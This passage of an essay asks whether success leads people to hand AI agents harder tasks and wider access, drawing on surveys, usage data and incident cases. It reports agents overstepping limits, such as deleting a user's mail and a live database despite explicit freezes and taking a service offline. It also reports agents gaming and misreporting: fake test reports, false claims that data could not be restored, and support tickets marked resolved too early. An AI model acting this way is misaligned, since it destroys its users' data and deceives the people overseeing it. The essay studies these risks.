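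Another participant expected to step in often at first, then give the system more independence once it had proved reliable. More trust was probably justified, because DoubleAgents learned from each user's edits and matched their wishes better on the second day. Long and colleagues then followed two organizers through three real events, lasting between four and twelve days, in which the system helped to invite 27 speakers. The organizers kept the power to approve every action, so the trials can't show whether they would eventually have given it up.

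Many programmers who are still asked for approval give it without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. The share was 36% for access to the internet or connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

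Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. But they questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether anyone had become less careful over time. Quick approval can also be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless.

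Wider access is the kind of promotion with the least evidence. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers restricted what their agents could reach. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by its business customers' agents. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these estimates from isolated actions. Neither source followed the same people to see whether they gave their agents more access after good results.

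### Harder and different work

Anthropic's staff have given Claude Code harder tasks over time. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compared 200,000 Claude Code records from February and August 2025. The average difficulty of a task rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fixing a Python import error is typical of the lower score, and building a caching system is typical of the higher one. The average session's longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

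The kinds of work changed too. Building new features rose from 14% to 37% of sessions, and planning or designing code rose from 1% to 10%. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much each kind of work grew in total.

In interviews with 53 of the staff, many described starting with simple tasks and gradually handing over more complex ones. One engineer compared this to their use of Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. Accounts like this are the most direct evidence that success leads people to delegate more. But they rely on memory, the interviewees work for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong views may have been more likely to volunteer. Interviewees also said they changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

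In a survey of 132 people, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Respondents preferred to give Claude tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes, or boring.

Customers are also giving agents bigger tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% in seven months. It rose by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so the overall increase did not come only from a shift towards more expensive kinds of work. That shift also happened, as fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing documents and analysing data together doubled to about 20%.

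Price is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a long, dull job can cost more than a short, tricky one, and Anthropic calls its estimates coarse. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two per person. They can show that the typical task became more valuable, but not that individual users moved on to harder tasks.

People who knew more about the task let Claude do more at a time. An expert's request set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a beginner's. Anthropic judged expertise separately for each task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert in reconciling accounts. Some of the growth in delegation may come from people learning how to describe and check a job, rather than trusting the agent more.

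Harder work does not always come with less supervision. *Learning Curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an Economic Index report, examined a week of Claude.ai conversations from February 2026. People who had signed up earlier made more demanding requests, which took almost one more year of schooling to understand for each extra year since sign-up. Yet people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work back and forth with it. The year before, Anthropic had guessed that experienced users would automate more.

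These longer-standing users also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 when it also controlled for model, country and type of use. Claude itself judged whether users had succeeded. People may learn to use Claude better over time, or those who do well with it may be more likely to keep using it.

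The evidence on checking therefore differs between Claude.ai and Claude Code. This may be because a programmer can often run tests on a finished job, whereas someone drafting an investment memo has to read each version. If so, people give up step-by-step approval mainly where they have another way to find mistakes, which would be reasonable.

### Work that people keep

Success may not be enough to make people hand over work they care about. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft what they wanted and didn't want AI to handle. They used 1,535 answers about particular tasks to work out the most independence each developer would accept. In 74% of cases, the developer would either do the work themselves or insist on approving the AI's work before it took effect. In 10%, the AI could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16%,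 it could act with almost no human involvement.

Developers often refused to give AI more independence for reasons that had little to do with its ability. They accepted less independence for tasks they identified with, and some said they enjoyed programming. They were most reluctant about a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. Their odds of accepting a higher level of independence for these tasks were a third of those for writing code. Better agent performance is unlikely to change the mind of a developer who wants to mentor a new colleague because "relationships are important."

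Feeling responsible for the outcome also made people less willing to let AI produce the work. But the odds that a developer would let AI decide without requiring approval rose by 20% for each standard deviation increase in how demanding the task was. This is less reassuring, because work that takes a lot of thought to do often takes a lot of thought to check.

In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, developers with more AI experience were willing to give AI more independence, as we would expect if people delegate more as they gain experience. But the developers were surveyed only once, and those who like giving AI control may have used it more. The survey also measured how much independence developers would accept, while Wu and colleagues asked how much developers actually gave their agents.

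In Wu and colleagues' survey, independence varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities such as testing and planning for 2.1%. Most of the rest could reflect individual habits for particular tasks or measurement error. At Microsoft, too, the factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the kind of task, explained only 7% of the variation in developers' answers, but allowing for differences between individual developers raised this to 49%.

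Software design may be one reason activity matters so little in practice. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents apply permissions to a whole session or project. A developer who turns on auto-approve because an agent writes good tests may then leave it on when the agent starts changing a database, which promotes the agent to database work without her making any decision about that work.

### Companies and mandates

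Large companies are using agents more widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. Scaling means expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business, which need not involve harder tasks. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. Scaling was most common in IT, but only 12% of all respondents reported it there.

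Profits do not obviously explain this expansion. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 37% of respondents said AI had some effect on earnings, the same share as the year before. If companies used agents more because agents had made them money, we might expect that share to have grown.

The flat figure is still weak evidence either way. The companies that expanded could be the ones that were already profiting, and the question was about AI in general, not agents specifically. A manager may also count a faster report as a success long before any gain appears in the accounts. The figure also doesn't show that companies have delegated more than is profitable, because it leaves out the size of the gains or losses.

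A company may also delegate more because an executive has ordered it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to double their accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) with the help of AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

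Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as that developer used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The announcement alone did not make people more productive, but it may have started the growth by persuading some of them to try AI, with experience sustaining it.

This study comes closer than most to following individuals because it compares developers' output before and after they adopted AI. But it counts accepted changes, not the tasks each developer gave an agent. A developer whose output doubled could have delegated harder tasks, delegated more tasks of the same kind, or become better at giving instructions.

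The mandate had a clearer effect on checking. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more changes than human review did. This is a promotion in the sense of less human checking. But reviewers had more code to read in the same number of hours, which could explain the shift even if the company had seen no evidence that the agents had become more reliable.

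Other developers describe the same pressure. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produced, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Users in this position may check less even when their agent's track record gets worse.

### Other reasons for the growth

Better models could account for much of the growth. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 between the two months in its staff study, and giving a better agent harder work is not a mistake. Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain the growth in later months, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each release. But people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so sudden improvements in the models could still produce gradual changes in use.

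In the Jellyfish data, the longest turns held steady at about 70 to 100 minutes while people used Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7 they started lower, rose above 150 minutes and settled near 90 by late April. jellyfishresearch interprets this as users exploring what each new model can do until they reach a stable range. If so, a release prompts people to try longer tasks whether or not the old model had just succeeded, and some later return to shorter ones.

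Users could also be delegating too little. Anthropic argues that models can handle more independence than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the opposite of the Peter principle, because results improved as supervision fell. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code's longest turns last 42 minutes, while METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours. But METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable.

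Changes in who uses an agent can create a trend or hide one. Suppose 100 people each raise their average task from two hours to three, while 100 new users arrive with one-hour tasks. The overall average is still two hours, even though every established user now gives the agent longer tasks. Something like this may have happened on Claude.ai. Anthropic valued tasks there by the wages of people who do such work, and the average fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November 2025 and February 2026 as more casual users joined. If many professionals joined instead, the average task would become harder without anyone changing what they delegate.

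People who leave are a bigger problem, because failures drove some of them away. Suppose 100 people try an agent and use it equally often, and 20 of them turn on auto-approve on the first day. Over the following months, 50 of the other 80 stop using the agent. The share of sessions with auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed a setting since the first day.

Some users give up when things go wrong. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, beginners abandoned 19% and everyone else 5% to 7%. People who abandon a session may keep using the product, but those who do so often are probably less likely to reach their 750th session. The Claude.ai data also exclude anyone who had stopped using it by February 2026, and Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users. All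 of these sources therefore miss many of the people who stopped giving agents harder work after a failure.

Default settings alone could explain the rise in auto-approve. Everyone who installs Claude Code starts with manual approval, so users who would prefer auto-approve have to switch to it. If they take a few weeks to find the setting, its use will grow with experience even if they learn nothing about the agent's reliability. A product that started everyone on auto-approve would help show whether users are learning to trust the agent or just finding the setting they prefer. If its experienced users switched to manual approval, the growth in Claude Code would look more like the latter.

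### The missing study

To test whether success makes people delegate more, researchers would have to follow the same people using the same model and compare what they do after a success and after a failure. Anthropic can link a person's Claude Code sessions, so it could make a rough comparison from existing records, but looking only at the next task would give the wrong answer.

Suppose a user tosses a coin to choose between short and long tasks, ignoring the agent's earlier results. The agent completes 90% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones. The table shows what a researcher would find.

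| Result of the last task | Chance that it was long | Chance that the next one is long |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 36% | 50% |
| Failure | 83% | 50% |

She seems to respond to a success by choosing harder work and to a failure by choosing easier work, although she does neither. Successes come mostly from short tasks and failures from long ones, so the next task is likely to be longer after a success and shorter after a failure. This is regression to the mean again, this time in task difficulty.

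Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing people who had just given the agent equally difficult tasks. But a person who explains a task well is more likely to see it succeed, and may also delegate a harder one next. An experiment would be more convincing. Since an agent's results vary between attempts, researchers could run each participant's task several times, keep one good result and one bad one, and deliver one of them at random. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, and the tasks would have to be ones where a bad result did no harm.

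The participant would then choose the agent's next task. Researchers would record how long and difficult that task was, whether it was a new kind of work, what access she granted, how much she checked and whether she had noticed the failure. If 50% of participants chose a harder task after a success and 40% did after a failure, the study would need just under 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

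The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues came close to this design, but the bids measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they would trust it with harder tasks.

A study that gave participants only one choice about how much to delegate would test only whether delegation grows after success. To test whether people delegate too much, the study would have to run for many rounds, add up the losses from failures, and keep some participants on easier tasks for comparison. It would also have to keep participants who stopped using the agent in the data and count them as delegating nothing.

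Vendors replace their models every few months, so researchers would need to keep the original model available until the study ended. A second group could switch to a new model halfway through, which would show whether people give the new model harder work because the old one did well.

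## What happens when an agent is given too much?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the most direct evidence comes from individual cases in which an agent did well, was given more to do and then failed. A case must meet three conditions to fit the Peter principle. There must be a record of the earlier success. The owner must then have given the agent a wider task or wider access. And the failure must be one that the earlier work could not have revealed, because an owner who ignores a fault she has seen is making a different mistake. Many well-known disasters don't meet the first condition, because people often give an agent wide access on its first day.

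### From a test inbox to a real one

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, to sort her email. She had it read a small "toy" inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This worked for weeks. She then gave it her real inbox with the same instruction, and it began deleting her mail.

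Yue explained the cause on X, in posts that Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the agent compresses earlier text to make room, which is called compaction. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction to wait.

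This case meets all three conditions. The small inbox never filled the window, so more weeks of success with it would not have exposed the fault. The work was the same kind as before. Yue still told the agent to ask first, so she hadn't become careless about checking, but she had never tested that safeguard on an inbox of this size.

She also explained why she had moved on to the real inbox: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks." People rarely state so plainly that success led them to delegate more, but this is one person's explanation after the event. Her account of the cause could also be incomplete. She had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one.

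Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down. The agent told her afterwards that it had saved a rule in its memory to get her approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than an instruction given in conversation, but the agent could still break it and delete mail. Windows Central does not report whether she let the agent back into her real inbox.

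### From a prototype to a live database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds software from descriptions in plain English. He built a prototype in a few hours and, according to TechSpot, praised the tool as a great starting point, even if it couldn't produce finished software. He then built an app for SaaStr's members. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes.

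The agent had clearly succeeded earlier, and its task had grown from a prototype into an app with real data. But Lemkin had not decided to widen its access. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr admits its staff never imagined, so the agent could reach everything throughout. That access became far more dangerous once the database held real records, without anyone having to approve a change.

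The third condition is doubtful. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to change the code, and NDTV reports that Lemkin complained the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and fake test reports. At least some of this probably happened before the deletion. If so, Lemkin had already seen the agent ignore instructions and misreport its work, and the failure was less surprising than Yue's.

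The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. He told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. Press reports also repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which deserves little weight as an explanation because the agent had already been wrong about restoring the data.

On 18 July Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund (SFist, 2025). Masad also announced that the company would keep test and live databases apart, make it easier to restore old versions, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

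Lemkin kept using Replit and gave its agent much more to do. SaaStr later described more than ten apps he had built this way and put into live use, including one that had over 500,000 users in 45 days. In 2026 it said it ran its business with three people and more than 21 AI agents. The agents include a marketing agent called 10K and a customer service agent, which SaaStr built on Replit.

This looks like promotion after failure, which is stranger than anything in Peter and Hull, but it may have been sensible. Replit had fixed the fault that did the most damage, and SaaStr credits its agents with more than $1.5 million in revenue. That figure is SaaStr's own, though, and SaaStr has featured Replit's chief executive at its conference. SaaStr also wrote soon after the incident that nobody could yet enforce a true code freeze on such a service, so at least one fault remained when Lemkin carried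 on.

SaaStr concluded from the episode that agents should start with minimal permissions and get wider access as they prove reliable. Yue had done something similar. Her agent had worked well for weeks on a small inbox, but she had no comparable evidence about a large one. Lemkin may now be taking a similar risk. He never restarts 10K's context because he considers a window of over a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads) effectively infinite. Yue's agent failed when its window filled up, and an agent that never restarts will eventually fill even a larger window.

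### Access that outlasts its purpose

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in a much larger set of failures. They took 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people. Two researchers read the source reports and sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several types. They also recorded whether a person took part in each step (453 incidents) or the system led the work (242 incidents).

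Wang and colleagues call one type of incident overextension of delegated authority, in which permission that a user gave for one purpose extends to other purposes. Of the 44 incidents of this type, 28 involved systems that led the work. Those 28 make up 12% of all incidents with high autonomy, while the other 16 make up 4% of the rest. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the databases contain only reported incidents.

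One of these incidents took place at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, an engineer assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. That access let it make a change that normally needs two people's approval. It deleted and rebuilt the environment of a live system, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

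Wang and colleagues classify a similar failure at PocketOS as a different type. A coding agent doing a routine job on a test system used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

Both accounts show how an agent can end up with too much access, but neither mentions any earlier success, so they don't show that anyone gave the agent more because it had done well. The definition of overextension doesn't require success either. It also covers a case in which Microsoft's Copilot kept showing material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

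Access left over from an earlier job could still make an escalation more dangerous. An owner who is pleased with an agent's bug fixes may give it the next job without removing the permissions from the last one, just as auto-approve stays on when the work changes. At PocketOS, removing access after the deletion had begun would have been too late. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of them the system was leading the work.

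For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which the model sorted into 23 categories. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, nearly all of the model's labels were correct, but it had missed about a third of the failures.

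Few of these failures resemble the famous ones. The largest category was agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%), followed by agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%). Actions outside the task made up 7.5%, and consequential actions taken without asking 4.2%. None of the 23 categories covers access carried over from an earlier task, so the study provides no second estimate to compare with Wang and colleagues' 44 incidents.

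Mittal and colleagues excluded posts about an agent that simply couldn't do the work, such as one that failed to solve a coding problem. That makes sense for a study of how agents behave, but it leaves out the kind of failure the Peter principle is about.

One trend in the posts could be a sign of escalation. Over the 18 months, the share of failures in which an agent departed from its instructions or plan fell from 31% to 21%, while the share involving wasted time and money or work that stopped too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks, which offer more room for waste. But these are shares of all reported failures, so the second could also have risen just because the first fell, without those failures becoming more common.

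### Does failure reverse the promotion?

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 regular users of agents. Participants read about five kinds of failure and rated how serious each was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate afterwards. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who only thought it plausible. They also rated their willingness to delegate again about 0.9 points higher.

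So living through a failure does not seem to put people off. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk when they have read about it than when they have experienced it. But they recruited only people who already used agents often, so their survey, like the data on growing delegation, probably missed those who had given up after a bad failure. The failures people remembered may also have been milder than the ones they read about.

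Two participants who were willing to delegate again changed how they did it. One threw away everything an agent had changed outside its task, redid the fix personally, and from then on always read the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. The other began to settle the design with the agent before letting it write code, and set limits on its time. Both partly reversed the agent's promotion by supervising it more closely while still delegating to it.

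The most common long-term remedy among experienced users was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies they described. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely than experienced users to favor changing the agent's permissions. The experienced users' preference for changing instructions is a little worrying, because Yue's agent failed by losing an instruction. It could have lost the same instruction without doing any harm if it had not had permission to delete mail.

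A small experiment with OpenClaw suggests which responsibilities people most want to take back from an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent for five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account, and the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one.

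| Task | How successful it was | Trust in the agent | Wish that it would ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Email a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, even though the task was to send an email and most thought the one it sent was adequate. One said they expected the agent to stop for a review even after they told it to send the email. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had waited for approval.

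Pochampally and colleagues think the email drew a stronger reaction than the assignment because nobody can take an email back and another person sees it. Their experiment can't separate these two causes. Importance alone doesn't explain the reaction, since submitting the wrong assignment would have been worse than sending a clumsy email. But the agent only recommended a file, and the student could check it before doing anything. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect the writing.

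The students' distrust was limited to the action that caused it. If they did the tasks in the order listed, their trust in the agent fell to 3.10 for the email and recovered to 3.95 for the internships a few minutes later. None of them ruled out using such an agent in future, although nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. They seem to have wanted to stop it from sending email but let it keep doing everything else.

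These results don't fit Peter's account very well. He assumed that a failed employee stays where he is, whereas Lemkin, the students and Mittal and colleagues' participants all wanted something to change after a failure. They wanted another check, a clearer instruction or a safer product, but none of them wanted to return the agent to its old, smaller job. Whether such changes are enough depends on whether they address the actual fault and how long people keep them up. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, a visible failure made people more careful, but the effect may have worn off after a single success.

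### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Cases like Yue's show that an escalation can end in failure, but not how often it does. If newspapers reported ten disasters in a year that followed the promotion of an agent, the failure rate would be one in 20 if owners had promoted 200 agents that year, and one in 20,000 if they had promoted 200,000. The reports would look the same either way, because an owner whose agent moves from a small inbox to a large one and sorts it correctly has nothing to report. Mittal and colleagues deliberately removed success stories from their data, and the incident databases accept only failures or controversies.

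To show that earlier success is to blame when promoted agents fail, researchers would need a complete count of promotions and the failure rate of agents given the same access on the first day. If the first-day agents fail more often than the promoted ones, a period of success on easier work offers some protection, even though it sometimes misleads people, as it misled Yue.

Reports of failures are also a poor guide to which failures are common. Mittal and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often Reddit users reported each kind of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the reported failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Memory also seemed unreliable, since only about half of the participants described a specific failure of this kind when asked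 at the start for an example of an agent letting them down. An agent's track record may therefore also omit failures that its owner noticed but has forgotten.

Fame also affects which cases become widely known. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue's post drew close to 10 million views and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of a technology congress in Barcelona. A safety researcher losing control of an agent makes a good story, whereas an accountant who lost the same emails would probably have told a few colleagues. Lemkin also had a large following, which is why his later successes are on record.

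### Mediocre work that nobody notices

Yue saw her emails disappearing, and Lemkin found an empty database. Failures like these are alarming, but they make people act. B. Lunt, by contrast, did his job rather badly for years without causing a disaster, and the school carried on. An agent in the same position might answer complaints politely but slightly wrongly for months, and no single event would prompt its owner to reconsider.

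Wang and colleagues classified 152 of their incidents as errors that nobody noticed until they had affected later actions or other people. In one, an agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the fault, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users. In another, the consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references and an invented quotation from a judge. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

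The database can only include errors that someone eventually noticed, so it leaves out undiscovered errors and work that contains no definite error but is worse than what a person would have done. The 152 incidents are therefore much better evidence that people can overlook failures than of how much they overlook.

The survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that serious failures may be among the hardest to notice. Across the 23 categories, participants tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and participants may have rated a failure as serious partly because it would be hard to notice. They also reported less experience of the failures they expected to be harder to notice, though some may have encountered those failures without knowing it.

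An agent can also make a shortcut look like success, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who had judged an agent by how quickly it resolved customers' support requests. The agent began to mark requests as resolved before the customers had confirmed that anything was fixed, so by that measure it would have qualified for more responsibility.

Small losses that go unnoticed can easily add up to more than one large, obvious loss. Suppose the furniture seller gets 200 complaints a year. When she answers them herself, 80% of the customers come back, and when her assistant answers them, 70% do. If a returning customer is worth $300 in profit, the assistant's replies cost her $6,000 a year. A mistaken refund of $4,000 would cost her less, but she would see it on her bank statement and take away the assistant's access to refunds. She is less likely to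 notice the lost customers, because they don't write to say why they left.

Everyone at the school can see that Peter's principal is failing, but the furniture seller has to find out that her assistant is. She could send a random half of the complaints to the assistant, answer the rest herself, and compare how many customers came back in each half. She would need about 290 complaints in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% of customers coming back. At 200 complaints a year, that would take almost three years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

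## Which promotion designs limit the damage in firms?

Employers have tried or considered many ways to limit the damage from bad promotions. Some change who gets the job, while others make mistakes easier to undo. The table lists the main designs and the kind of evidence behind each, though only two rest on field data from firms.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
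| Higher standard or longer record | Luck | Models | Able people stay in the wrong job |
| Evidence about the next job | Role mismatch | Field data, with mixed results | Top performers may leave |
| Random promotion | Role mismatch | Models | Wastes good candidates when competence carries over |
| Training after promotion | Role mismatch | Models | Time and money |
| Performance pay | Promotion used as a reward | Field data, incomplete | Larger pay gaps between colleagues |
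| Specialist career ladder | Promotion used as a reward | Practice | More senior salaries |
| Trial period or demotion | Luck and role mismatch | Models and practice | Disruption and stigma |
| Slow rise, sharp cut | Luck and role mismatch | None yet, only a proposal | Able people spend years in easy jobs |
| Up-or-out rule | People stuck in jobs they do badly | Practice | Good workers leave too |

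### Choosing better candidates

A firm can guard against luck by raising its promotion standard, as in Lazear's model, but a high standard also excludes most of the suitable workers. Judging workers on a longer record reduces this problem. In Lazear's example, ability and luck vary equally, and a worker needs an ability of 2 to suit the difficult job. A firm that sees only one result should require a score of 4. If it waits for ten results, with fresh luck each time, it can require an average of just 2.2. The share of suitable workers it promotes then rises from less than one in ten to about six in ten.

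Judging people on a longer record delays their promotion. Lazear points out that a perfect measure of someone's ability would be useless if it arrived on the day she retired, because she would have spent her whole career in the old job. Long records therefore suit work that produces results every week better than work in which one project takes three years.

Neither remedy does much about role mismatch. To address that, a firm can test candidates for the skills managers need, and even an imprecise test may predict their performance as managers better than a precise measure of how well they do their current job. Suppose that sales correlate at 0.2 with performance as a manager, while results on an exercise in planning a team's work correlate at 0.5. If a firm promoted the top 16% on sales, its new managers would perform on average 0.3 standard deviations better than the typical candidate would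 in that role. If it promoted the top 16% on the exercise instead, the difference would be 0.76.

The field evidence is mixed. Benson and colleagues could use firms' existing records to predict who would manage better, but in the Management Science study, promotions got worse after supervisors began to rate potential. Some of the best performers also leave when firms pass them over.

### Promoting the best, the worst or anyone

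Pluchino and colleagues used their simulation to find out which promotion rule suits a firm that has no evidence about the next job and does not know whether competence carries over to it.

Their model firm has 81 people on the bottom level, then 41, 21, 11 and 5, and one person at the top. Everyone has an age and a competence score out of 10, and the starting scores follow a bell curve centered around 7. Each simulated year, people leave if they reach retirement age or their competence falls below 4. The firm then fills the empty posts from the top down and hires new people at the bottom. Its efficiency is the sum of everyone's competence, with more weight on higher posts, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

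Pluchino and colleagues tested each promotion rule under two assumptions about a worker's competence after promotion. Under the "common sense" hypothesis, she keeps her old score, give or take a point. Under the "Peter hypothesis", she gets a new score, drawn at random from the same bell curve as a new recruit's. They simulated each combination 50 times, for 1,000 years each time. The table gives the change from the firm's initial efficiency.

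| Whom the firm promotes | Competence carries over | New competence is unrelated to old |
|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |
| The best 47% of the time, otherwise the worst | +1.5% | +1.5% |

The success of promoting the worst worker follows from the Peter hypothesis, under which every promotion replaces the worker's old score with a new one that averages about 7. Someone who scored 9 will probably do worse after a promotion, while someone who scored 5 will probably do better. Promoting the worst therefore gives weak workers another chance and keeps the best workers in jobs they are good at.

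A firm should promote its best workers if it knows that competence carries over to the new job, and its worst if it knows that competence doesn't. Random promotion is not the best rule in either case. It helps only a firm that doesn't know which is true, and only because it avoids a loss either way.

If there is a 50% chance that competence carries over to the new job, promoting the worst performers gains 3.5% on average, while random promotion gains 1.5%. Promoting the best gains the most when that chance is above about 61%, and promoting the worst gains the most when it is below. The three rules tie at 61%, so random promotion never beats both of the others on average. It instead protects a firm that fears choosing the wrong rule.

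*Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations* (Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo, 2011) makes the model more realistic. One version has 341 people on five levels, and each manager has four direct subordinates. Under the Peter hypothesis, the firm first promotes its best people for 1,000 months. When it then switches to random promotion from everyone on the level below, its efficiency rises by about 5% over the next 20 years. Making half of the promotions random raises efficiency by about 2%.

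Pluchino and colleagues also tested a mix of posts in which competence carried over to only some of them. Random promotion beat promoting the best performers only when more than half of the posts needed skills unrelated to the previous job.

Under the Peter hypothesis, where competence in one job doesn't carry over to the next, promoting the best performer did less damage when each manager's replacement had to come from that manager's own four subordinates. Efficiency was about 3% higher than when the replacement could come from the whole level below, because the best of four people is usually not as good as the best on the whole level, so the firm loses less by moving them. Where competence mostly carries over, the same restriction does harm because it often keeps the best person on the level out of the higher post.

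Neither simulation includes morale. Workers would have a reason to work badly if the firm promoted its worst performers, and less reason to work well if it promoted at random. Pluchino and colleagues reply that staff in a very large company probably don't know how their managers decide on promotions. That seems optimistic, because workers in the sales data were much more likely to leave after the firm promoted a teammate they had outsold.

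### When skills partly carry over

Most real promotions fall between the two assumptions. Rajguru and colleagues simulated such promotions among 100,000 workers with four skills each, comparing six promotion rules over 100 time steps. They measured efficiency as the average performance of all workers. The last column covers only the hierarchy whose jobs differ sharply.

| Promotion rule | Efficiency, jobs differ sharply | Efficiency, jobs change gradually | Promotions followed by a drop |
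|---|---|---|---|
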